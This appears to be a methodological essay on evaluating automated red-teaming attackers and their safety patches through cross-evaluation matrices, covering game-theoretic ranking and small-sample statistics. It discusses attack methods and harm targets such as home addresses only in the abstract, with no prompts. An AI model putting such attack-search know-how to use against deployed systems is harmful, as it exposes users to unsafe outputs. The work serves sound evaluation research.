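The tie on Qwen is not unusual for Nash averaging. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar tie in AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks such as database use and web shopping. GPT-4 led on every task except web shopping, but the equilibrium put 86.5% of its weight on that task, and GPT-4 tied with the generally weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

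They also found that Nash averaging can discard most of the data. When they compared eight programs on 54 Atari games, the equilibrium used only four of the games. After they added scores for humans and for a player that moves at random, it again used four games, but only one was the same. Nash averaging also requires the scores for different tasks to be on a comparable scale. On raw Atari scores, a skiing game with very large negative scores would have received all the weight. This is less of a problem in a cross-evaluation matrix, where every cell is a percentage from the same judge.

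Lanctot, Larson and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and they recommend a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. For each pair of agents, the rule takes the number of tasks on which the first did better and subtracts the number on which the second did better. It then uses these differences as the payoffs of a game, and the game's equilibrium gives each agent a weight. An agent that wins a majority of tasks against every other agent gets all the weight, as GPT-4 does on AgentBench. If there is a cycle at the top, the agents in it share the weight. Removing the winners and repeating the calculation gives a full ranking.

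In the Qwen table, the attackers are the voters and the patches are the candidates. The Active Attacks patch does better than the PPO + Novelty patch against five of the six attackers, so it wins that comparison instead of tying. It also beats every other patch.

This method ignores the size of each lead, which affects the vote for second place. GFlowNet's patch beats PPO + Novelty's by four votes to two, but two of its four votes come from ICL and SFT. Both patches stop more than 99% of those attackers' prompts, and GFlowNet's leads by half a point on each. Without those two votes, the result would be a tie. PPO + Novelty's patch leads by 32 points in its own column, but that also counts as one vote.

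Maximal lotteries are also only partly protected against copies, because adding a copy of a task changes the result even though adding a copy of an agent does not. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues intend this, because it lets evaluators give important tasks more weight. In a cross-evaluation matrix, a new attacker usually adds both a patch and a column. If the new attacker were a near-copy of GFlowNet, its patch would do no harm as a candidate, but its column would in effect count GFlowNet's column twice.

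### A different winner for each kind of prompt

These methods each produce one set of scores for a whole table. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a type of prompt or group of users. The payoff for agent j against agent k is the share of people who prefer j minus the share who prefer k. The agents with weight in the equilibrium are the winners for that context.

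In red-teaming, the context could be the category of harm. One attacker may search thoroughly for privacy failures while another does better on violence, and a single average hides the difference. Researchers could build a separate matrix for each category from prompts they already have, though each cell would then be based on fewer successful attacks.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues also deal with the jumps that affect Nash averaging. They add a penalty to the game that guarantees a single equilibrium and limits how fast it can move. If κ is the strength of the penalty, then in suitable units:

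change in the weights ≤ change in the payoffs / κ

Errors in the payoffs still change the weights, and can change them a lot if the penalty is weak. The researchers describe a penalty on the squares of the weights as a common choice. This penalty favors equal weights, so a strong one would again give extra influence to an attacker entered twice. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues had already noted that a more stable approximation to the equilibrium is no longer immune to copies.

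Gaps in the data are another difficulty, because people usually compare only a few agents in any one context. The 2026 method corrects for this, but it assumes that, within a given context, whether a comparison is missing is unrelated to how it would have turned out. That assumption would be hard to defend for the table by Kwon and colleagues, because they chose which four of their nine attackers to build patches from, and one of the four was their own.

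### Comparing whole populations

A developer doesn't have to choose a single attacker. The more useful question may be whether one collection of attackers finds more than another, or whether a new attacker adds anything to the collection. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, introduced a measure for this, *relative population performance*. One player chooses from population P and the other from population Q. If A(i, j) is the margin of i over j, and p and q are the equilibrium mixes, then:

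performance of P against Q = sum over all pairs of p(i) × A(i, j) × q(j)

This is the average result when both sides choose as well as they can, and it is the same at every equilibrium. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) explain the idea in *NeuPL* with rock-paper-scissors. No single move is better than the others, but a player who can choose rock or paper will always beat one with only scissors.

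The measure behaves like coverage in two ways. Adding a member to a population never makes the population perform worse against any other population, just as adding an attacker to a collection never reduces the number of failure modes the collection has found. Adding a copy of an existing member or attacker leaves these results unchanged. An average of individual scores has neither property, since adding a weak member, or a copy of one, lowers it.

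In the earlier example with three failure modes, attackers A, B and C formed a cycle and had equal scores. But as a population, A and B beat C by 80 points, because they can always choose B. REINFORCE, PPO + Novelty and GFlowNet together lose to Active Attacks by 20.3 points on Qwen. PPO + Novelty loses by the same margin on its own, so by this measure the other two add nothing against Active Attacks.

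But the measure can underestimate what attackers achieve together. Players in a game take turns using the members of a population, whereas a developer can train one patch on everyone's prompts. In the three-mode example, alternating between A's patch and B's patch would let through half of C's prompts, while a combined patch would let through none. To measure the value of a collection, a researcher therefore has to build the combined patch and add it to the table as another row.

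The same problem affects a companion measure, *effective diversity*, which counts only differences among the agents with weight in the equilibrium. It is zero whenever one agent beats all the others. But a dominated attacker may have found a few serious failure modes that the dominant one missed, in which case its prompts would improve a combined patch.

### Groups of winners and spinning tops

*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes *α-Rank*, another alternative to the equilibrium. It uses a graph with arrows from each strategy to better responses. Following the arrows eventually leads to a group of strategies with no arrows leading out, and these strategies are the winners. The result is unique and easier to calculate than an equilibrium in games with many players.

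In the Qwen table, every path ends at Active Attacks. In the three-mode example, the group contains all three attackers, which is more accurate than an arbitrary ranking. The arrows show which attacker wins but not by how much, so the group can change if a narrow margin falls on the wrong side of zero by chance.

Under the spinning-top hypothesis, most cycles, in which strategies beat one another in a loop, occur among players of middling skill. The name comes from the shape of a game drawn with height as skill and width as the variety of strategies that form cycles. If the hypothesis held for attackers, a population of average ones would need many members to represent all the styles at that level. Six would probably be too few, but nobody knows whether current methods are at that level or at one with few cycles.

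### Where the comparison with games fails

The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won. In red-teaming, the threat model determines which attacks are allowed and the judge decides which ones succeeded, and changing either can change every cell in the matrix. Game researchers can also replay a match as often as they like and work with far larger populations of agents. According to Liu and colleagues, one StarCraft project trained nearly a thousand.

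Most of these methods also assume a symmetric game, in which both players choose from the same list. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues exclude generative adversarial networks from their theory because a generator and a discriminator do different jobs. Attackers and patched models do different jobs too. The head-to-head margin makes the table symmetric by treating an attacker and its patch as one player, but no such player exists in practice, because someone who attacks a model has no reason to care how good a patch their prompts would make.

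In small games, researchers can calculate the best possible reply to any strategy. This lets them measure *exploitability*, which is how much the players could gain in total if each switched to the best reply while the others stayed the same. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues measured it in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. Agents trained with their method won more against a fixed set of opponents than agents trained with an older method, but the older method's agents ended up less exploitable. A good record against known opponents therefore did not guarantee the best protection against new ones.

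Nobody can calculate the best possible attack on a language model, so a retrained attacker gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a patched model is.

The most important limitation of equilibrium methods is that the weights contain no information about opponents outside the table, although they protect a score from badly chosen opponents within it. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper will draw different conclusions from someone who has also seen scissors. An agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing. They conclude that, without further assumptions, researchers can infer little about the full game from a finite population. Similarly, they can infer little about how a patch would perform against new attackers from its success against every attacker in a matrix, however they weight the columns.

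### Searching for the missing opponent

Game researchers deal with missing opponents by training new ones. The *double oracle* algorithm begins with a small table and repeatedly adds the best reply to the strategies already in it. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds such a reply. Applied to red-teaming, the steps would be:

1. Test a few attackers against a few patches and fill in the table.
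2. Calculate the equilibrium, which gives a mix of patches and a mix of attackers.
3. Train a new attacker against the mix of patches, and a new patch against the mix of attackers.
4. Add both to the table, test them against everything in it, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when neither newcomer improves on what the table already contains.

For two-player games with a finite number of strategies, this procedure always reaches an equilibrium of the full game, but it may have to try every strategy first. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues extended it to games too large for exact replies by using reinforcement learning to find approximate ones. They called the general method *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. It also allows other mixes in step 3, such as training newcomers against only the latest opponent or against all previous opponents equally.

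Active Attacks already does part of this, because each new attacker trains against the latest patched model. A full oracle method would also keep the earlier patched models, test all the attackers against them, and use the results to decide what the next attacker trains on. *FORK* saves all its attackers and guardrails and tests them against one another, so it has most of the table that method needs.

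Ma, Yang and colleagues also applied the full approach to red-teaming, training growing populations of attackers and defenders. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of these methods, cites a paper called *Red teaming game*, apparently an earlier title of their study. The studies behind the main published matrices do not use their tables to choose the next opponent.

One likely reason is how much training the method takes. Each round requires new runs, and agents that start from scratch must relearn the same basic skills every time. Liu and colleagues reduce this repetition by storing the whole population in one neural network, so that new strategies can build on old ones. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is a more recent attempt to make the method more efficient.

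Knowing when to stop training is also hard. Liu and colleagues note that researchers can't easily distinguish a true best reply from one whose training has temporarily stalled. If an attacker finds nothing, the model may be well protected, or the attacker may have needed more time or a different starting point.

Even in a game with only four strategies, an oracle method can stop before finding a useful one, depending on how it chooses training opponents. Perez Nieves and colleagues describe a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that earns 0.4 points against each of the others, while an ordinary win earns 1. One variant of PSRO trains each agent only against opponents it beats or ties. Starting from rock, paper or scissors, it never finds the fourth move, because beating one familiar opponent earns more than 0.4. A method that trains against the equilibrium mix does find it,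 because rock, paper and scissors each average zero against that mix.

The Qwen table could serve as the start of such a search. The defender's equilibrium mix is 91.7% the Active Attacks patch and 8.3% PPO + Novelty's, and none of the six attackers succeeds against it with more than 2.7% of its prompts. Researchers could train a seventh attacker against this mix, which would take about a day at the speed Yun and colleagues report. If it succeeded with 30% of its prompts, the original table lacked an important attacker, and the new column would show which of the existing patches stop it. A success rate of only 3% would be some evidence that this kind of attacker has few vulnerabilities left to find, unless its training had stalled.

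## Statistical errors in small matrices

A coverage claim also depends on the rates in the table being accurate. Most published cells are averages over three runs of 1,024 prompts each. The runs often differ greatly, so the averages are less precise than the number of prompts makes them look, and some headline comparisons depend on one run or a handful of prompts.

### Five sources of chance

Chance affects a cell's value at five points. An attacker's training involves random choices, so two runs of the same method can produce different attacks. Patch training is also random. Researchers then sample prompts, and the patched model samples its responses. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, note that some models vary their answers even with a fixed random seed and the temperature, which controls randomness in sampling, set to zero. Finally, the judge scores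 the responses, and its mistakes depend on which ones it sees.

More data reduces some of these sources but not others. With S runs, n prompts per run and r responses per prompt, and if the sources are independent:

variance of a cell's average = (attacker variance + patch variance) / S + prompt variance / (S × n) + response variance / (S × n × r)

The last term includes any randomness in the judge. Only more runs reduce the first term, which seems to be by far the largest in the published tables. On Qwen, for example, 31.28% of Active Attacks prompts succeeded against GFlowNet's patch, with a standard deviation of 25.52 points across runs. Drawing 1,024 prompts at that success rate adds a standard error of about 1.4 points, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance, so using ten times as many prompts would barely reduce the uncertainty in the average.

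The published figures don't show how much of the variation comes from the attacker and how much from the patch. Researchers could find out by building several patches from one attacker's prompts. This would take little time, since Yun and colleagues needed 78 minutes for all the patching in a run of Active Attacks.

### Recovering the individual runs

The papers report means and standard deviations, which nearly determine the individual results when there are only three runs. No run can be more than 1.41 standard deviations from the mean, and if one is that far away, the other two must be equal. Success rates also can't go below 0% or above 100%, which often leaves only a narrow range of possible results.

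Papers calculate the standard deviation differently, so readers first need to know which formula each one uses. Yun and colleagues divide by the number of runs, so they report results of 0%, 0% and 100% as 33.33 ± 47.14. Kwon and colleagues divide by one less than the number of runs, which would give 33.33 ± 57.74 for the same results.

The table below applies this to the main comparison by Yun and colleagues, the success of Active Attacks against GFlowNet's patch.

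| Target model | Mean ± standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run | GFlowNet on Active Attacks' patch (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 31.28% ± 25.52 | 0–13% | 62–67% | 0.07% |
| Llama | 23.80% ± 7.15 | 14–19% | 29–34% | 0.00% |
| Gemma | 26.17% ± 37.01 | 0% | 78.5% | 0.65% |
| Mistral | 31.32% ± 19.41 | 4–18% | 45–59% | 0.26% |

Only one set of results for the three runs fits the Gemma figures. Active Attacks got 78.5% of its prompts past GFlowNet's patch in one run and none in the other two. GFlowNet succeeded with roughly 0.5% to 0.8% of its prompts in every run, so it did slightly better than Active Attacks in two of the three. Active Attacks' average lead of more than 25 points comes entirely from one run.

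The lead is more consistent on the other targets. Active Attacks was ahead in all three runs on Llama and Mistral and in at least two on Qwen. Across all four targets, it led in at least nine of the twelve runs, which is good evidence of an advantage but not of its size. The 95% t-interval for the mean of three runs is 2% to 46% on Llama, where the results varied least, and includes zero on the other three targets. These intervals assume normally distributed results, which is doubtful when runs tend either to succeed or to fail completely.

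### The 440-fold ratio

Yun and colleagues' headline ratio, 31.28% divided by 0.07%, is even less certain than its numerator. The 0.07% represents two successful prompts out of 3,072, across three runs of 1,024. The standard deviation of 0.09 points fits only if both successes came from the same run. GFlowNet therefore had no successes in the other two runs, where the ratio would be undefined.

Even rounding changes the ratio. Active Attacks had about 961 successes and GFlowNet had 2, a ratio of about 480. The published ratio is lower because the table rounds GFlowNet's rate of 2 in 3,072, or 0.065%, up to 0.07%. With one more success for GFlowNet, the ratio would have been about 320, and with one fewer it would have been about 961.

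For a count of two, the 95% Poisson interval for the true average is about 0.24 to 7.2. This alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 130 to 4,000. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval assumes that the prompts are independent and the numerator is exact.

The same division gives very different ratios for the other targets: about 40 for Gemma, 120 for Mistral and infinity for Llama. The differences in percentage points vary much less, from 24 to 31 across all four targets. A difference of 31 points also barely changes if GFlowNet has three successes instead of two.

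In Kwon and colleagues' main comparison, 22.53% against 0.03%, the lower figure comes from a single successful GFlowNet prompt. The ratio of the two rates is therefore imprecise, at about 690 with an interval from roughly 120 to 27,000. They don't report a ratio, though, and their conclusion depends only on the difference.

### Attackers that failed to train

The unpatched Qwen model stopped an average of 33.89% of PPO + Novelty's prompts over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.75 points. This means that it stopped 100% in one run, where the attacker had failed to learn an attack, and about 1% in each of the other two. The average therefore makes the attacker look moderately successful in general, which is misleading. The attacker also failed to learn an attack in one of the three runs on Gemma.

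A failed attacker raises the defense rate of every model in the table because it produces few attacks that work. The unpatched Qwen model has an average defense rate of 45.59% against the six attackers. About 33 of those points come from ICL and SFT, which hardly ever succeed, and another 5.6 come from PPO + Novelty's failed run. Only about 7 points come from the other three attackers, the ones that could have done much damage.

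The failure probably also weakened PPO + Novelty's own patch. That patch's average defense rate on Qwen was 88.53%, with a standard deviation of 15.08 points, so it averaged about 67% in one run and about 99% in the other two. It stopped only 28% of REINFORCE's prompts in the weak Qwen run and 25% in the one weak Gemma run. On Llama and Mistral, where no PPO + Novelty run failed, it always stopped at least 85% of REINFORCE's prompts. The published figures don't identify the runs, but a patch trained on prompts that never worked would explain this pattern.

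On Qwen, a successful run of PPO + Novelty produced a patch about as good as that of Active Attacks, which averaged 99.31%, so the two methods differ mostly in reliability on that target. Reliability doesn't explain the difference on Mistral, where every PPO + Novelty run succeeded but the patch still failed to block 72% of the prompts from Active Attacks.

Reliability is an advantage for a developer, but it differs from coverage, and developers can often fix a lack of it by checking the baseline and rerunning a failed attacker. Active Attacks loses only a fifth of its training if one of its five successive attackers fails. Five short runs of PPO + Novelty, without patching between them, would show how much of Active Attacks' advantage comes from restarting and how much from patching.

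### A thousand prompts but three attacks

Repetition also makes a sample of prompts less informative. The 1,024 prompts from Kwon and colleagues' PPO attacker contained only about three distinct attacks.

Suppose that none of PPO's 1,024 prompts succeeds against a patched model. If each prompt counts as an independent trial, the true success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If each distinct attack counts as a trial, there are only three, and the upper limit is 63%. The formula is the same in both cases:

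upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 / number of trials)

The right number of trials depends on the claim. It is 1,024 for the claim that this trained attacker's next prompt will probably fail, because the prompts are independent draws from the same attacker. It is closer to three for the claim that the patch resists the kinds of attack PPO can find. For a claim about what PPO would find if trained again, it is the number of training runs, which is also three.

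Between these extremes, survey statisticians use the *design effect*, which Kaur recommends for red-teaming. If prompts come in clusters of average size m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, then:

effective number of prompts = number of prompts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Every prompt counts in full when ρ is 0, and each cluster counts only once when ρ is 1. No published matrix includes a value for ρ, so the table below uses three assumed values. It starts from the prompts that worked on Kwon and colleagues' unpatched target, with the unique attacks treated as clusters of equal size.

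| Attacker | Working prompts | Unique attacks | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 939 | 3 | 29 | 6 | 3 |
| GFlowNet | 960 | 18 | 152 | 35 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 948 | 134 | 590 | 235 | 134 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Jailbreak-R1 has fewer than a tenth as many working prompts as GFlowNet, but at a correlation of 0.5 it provides about twice as much information. Kaur cautions that the effective number is only an approximation and recommends calculating the final interval with a model that includes the clustering.

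### How much a clean cell can prove

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the most that one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, one of elevated risk and one of acceptable risk. If a model fails on a share p of prompts under the first hypothesis and p/2 under the second, then a test of n independent prompts with no failures multiplies the odds of elevated risk by:

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

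A result near 0 is strong evidence of safety, and a result near 1 is almost none. The table applies the formula to a cell with no successful attacks, for three possible numbers of independent trials.

| Failure rates compared | 1,024 trials | 134 trials | 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% vs. 0.5% | 0.006 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% vs. 0.05% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% vs. 0.005% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

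A cell with no failures in 1,024 independent prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%. With 134 trials, the number of unique attacks from Stable-GFlowNet, the evidence is weak even against 1%. Kaur calculates that reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts without a failure at a failure rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%.

The ceiling also limits when a successful attack is stronger evidence than a blocked one. Kaur finds that, in a test of 520 prompts, this holds only for failure rates below about 0.13%. At a rate of 1%, seeing no failures is 1.4 times as informative as seeing a single failure, because several would be expected.

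These calculations assume that every prompt is an independent trial. When an attacker adapts as it searches, Kaur counts each search as one trial, however many prompts it includes. The strength of the evidence then depends on how much the attacker's success rate differs between safe and unsafe models. If an attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed search divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed search leaves those odds unchanged.

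For the same reason, PPO's results in the table by Kwon and colleagues are uninformative. PPO fails about as often against a weak patch as against a strong one, while Stable-GFlowNet's success rates range from 0.75% to 83% across the same patches.

Kaur also recommends a *positive control*, a model with a known weakness used to check that the attacker works. The baseline row already provides one, and a failed run shows up there immediately if researchers publish each run separately. But the baseline model is unpatched and therefore easy to attack, so a model with a mediocre patch would be a more demanding control.

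### How the choice of columns changes the ranking

In the six-column table by Yun and colleagues, the ICL and SFT columns may not be separate measurements. Across the four target models, the two attackers have the same mean and standard deviation, to two decimal places, in 25 of the 28 rows. This is very unlikely for two methods that write different prompts, so one column may be a copy of the other.

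These two columns mainly make every patch look better. Without them, the unpatched Qwen model's average defense rate falls from 45.6% to 18.9%, and the ICL patch's falls from 49.2% to 24.3%. The next table shows how the four strongest patches on Qwen score under six rules.

| Scoring rule | Active Attacks | GFlowNet | PPO + Novelty | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six columns | 99.3% | 89.3% | 88.5% | 87.7% |
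| Without ICL and SFT | 99.1% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 82.0% |
| Without each patch's own attacker | 99.3% | 87.2% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Without the PPO + Novelty column | 99.7% | 93.5% | 86.2% | 91.9% |
| Without the GFlowNet column | 99.2% | 87.2% | 90.2% | 87.6% |
| Worst column only | 97.1% | 67.9% | 76.1% | 66.4% |

Active Attacks comes first under every rule. Removing the two weak attackers or the diagonal doesn't change the order of the other three, but removing a single strong attacker does. GFlowNet's patch is second in the full table but last without the GFlowNet column. PPO + Novelty's patch can come second, third or fourth. Equilibrium weighting, which put PPO + Novelty's patch level with Active Attacks, is another rule readers could choose.

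These changes are unsurprising because results vary so much between runs. GFlowNet's patch leads PPO + Novelty's by 0.74 points in the full table, but their standard deviations are 11.5 and 15.1 points. Researchers would need more than 7,000 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Reporting the three patches as tied would be more accurate.

### Cycles that arise by chance

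Noise can also produce a cycle among attackers that have a true order. Suppose coin flips decide all three pairings among three attackers. Two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 25%.

Six attackers contain 20 groups of three, so coin flips would produce five cycles on average. The chance of no cycle at all is only about 2%. If w is an attacker's number of wins, the number of cycles in a full table is:

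cycles = number of groups of three − sum over all attackers of w(w − 1) / 2

With six attackers in perfect order, the wins are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The sum is 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 20, which leaves no cycles.

The Qwen table has a perfect order, but this is weaker evidence than the 2% figure suggests, because ICL and SFT were almost certain to lose to the other four. Even if coin flips had decided the pairings among those four, the chance of no cycle would have been 37.5%.

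A different result in one run could have created a cycle on Qwen. PPO + Novelty beat REINFORCE by 33.6% to 23.9%, and nearly all of its success came from a run in which almost 100% of its prompts worked. If only 70% had worked in that run, REINFORCE would have beaten PPO + Novelty, which would still have beaten GFlowNet, which would still have beaten REINFORCE. A reader might then have looked for complementary strengths that didn't exist.

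Before interpreting a cycle, researchers should check whether it appears in most runs. If it appears only in the averages, a different outlier run in each pairing may have produced it.

### When two success rates are comparable

More runs make a rate more precise but don't make two rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the underlying quantities be comparable even with perfect data. *Measurement validity* requires that the measured rates accurately reflect those quantities. Errors by the judge violate the second condition.

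They explain the first with a medical example. A trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would be misleading however many patients it had. They find a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreaks. One had an ASR of 89% using the best of 392 responses to each request, and the other had an ASR of 31% using only one response.

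Chouldechova and colleagues also simply asked Llama 2 each harmful question 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a somewhat different judge.

To check for coherence, they recommend specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker pursues, and the conditions of the attack. The definition of success is usually fixed within a cross-evaluation matrix, but not between matrices. For instance, Kwon and colleagues average the judge's scores over five responses to each prompt, so their rates aren't directly comparable with rates based on single responses.

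The goals are a bigger problem because each attacker chooses its own, such as network access for REINFORCE and home addresses for GFlowNet. If 40% of one attacker's prompts succeed and 20% of the other's do, the first may be better at attacking, or it may have chosen an easier goal.

Comparisons within a single attacker's column avoid this problem because they use the same prompts against different patched models, so a difference reflects the patches. In a head-to-head margin, both the prompts and the patched model differ. The margin can still be evidence about which attacker found more, but only under the assumptions about overlap and sampling described earlier, so it doesn't measure effectiveness directly, as two survival rates from the same trial would.

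The attack conditions also differ. Jailbreak-R1 did not train on the target, and only Active Attacks trained against patched models. Additional runs would make the comparisons more precise but would not correct for these unequal conditions.

### Better ways to report a small matrix

Official guidance on AI evaluation offers limited help with these tables. A best-practice document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on a draft that covers language model benchmarks. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors. This is useful advice, but an interval around a matrix cell can be badly wrong if the sample size used is the number of prompts when it should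 be the number of runs.

The simplest improvement is to publish the number of successes and prompts for every run. A cell would read "0, 0 and 2 of 1,024" instead of "0.07% ± 0.09". Readers could then see failed attackers and fragile ratios without reconstructing the runs from standard deviations.

Counts also help with cells that read "100.00 ± 0.00", as the Active Attacks patch does in every column on Llama. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula gives an interval of zero width when every result is the same. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For no successes in 1,024 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 0.4%. It covers only the randomness from sampling prompts, so it should accompany the results of the separate runs.

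Researchers often use *bootstrapping* to estimate uncertainty. They draw repeatedly from their results, with replacement, and see how much the average varies. With three runs, the chance of drawing the lowest result all three times is 1 in 27, which is more than 2.5%, so a 95% bootstrap interval extends from the lowest run to the highest. This range contains the true median only 75% of the time. With six runs, the range from lowest to highest contains it 97% of the time.

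Six runs would therefore be a reasonable minimum, taking 12 to 15 hours per attacker at the speed Kwon and colleagues report. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples of fewer than 15. These limits come from simulations of test items, not training runs, but there is no reason to expect three runs to behave better.

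Bootstrapping is more useful for prompts, as long as researchers resample whole clusters of similar attacks. If they resample individual prompts, a thousand versions of one attack will count as a thousand findings. PPO's three clusters are too few to bootstrap, so the paper should just list them.

A *multilevel model* can use the whole table at once to estimate the effects of attackers, patches and particular pairings, along with how much results vary between runs and between clusters. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to separate the sources of variation in benchmark scores. In a matrix, a multilevel model could estimate typical variation from all the attackers and targets together, which is more reliable than estimating it from three runs in each cell. The usual version assumes that results vary between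 runs along a bell curve, so researchers would need to model complete training failures separately.

Comparisons between patches should also be paired, meaning made on the same prompts, as both Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo recommend. On Qwen, for example, PPO + Novelty got about 96% of its prompts past GFlowNet's patch in one of three runs, and nearly 100% past REINFORCE's patch in one of three runs. The two patches differed by less than four points in every run if this was the same run, but by almost 100 points in two of the three if it wasn't. The published averages and standard deviations would be the same either way.

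A table of six attackers allows 15 head-to-head comparisons. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 54%. Arawjo's software corrects for this and puts methods that the data can't distinguish in the same band.

Researchers should choose the columns and the scoring rule before they see the results. They can set a minimum success rate on the unpatched model and decide how to handle failed runs and whether to count the diagonal. They can also recalculate the ranking with each attacker left out in turn. For the Qwen table, this takes a few minutes of arithmetic and shows that first place stays the same while the next three places change.
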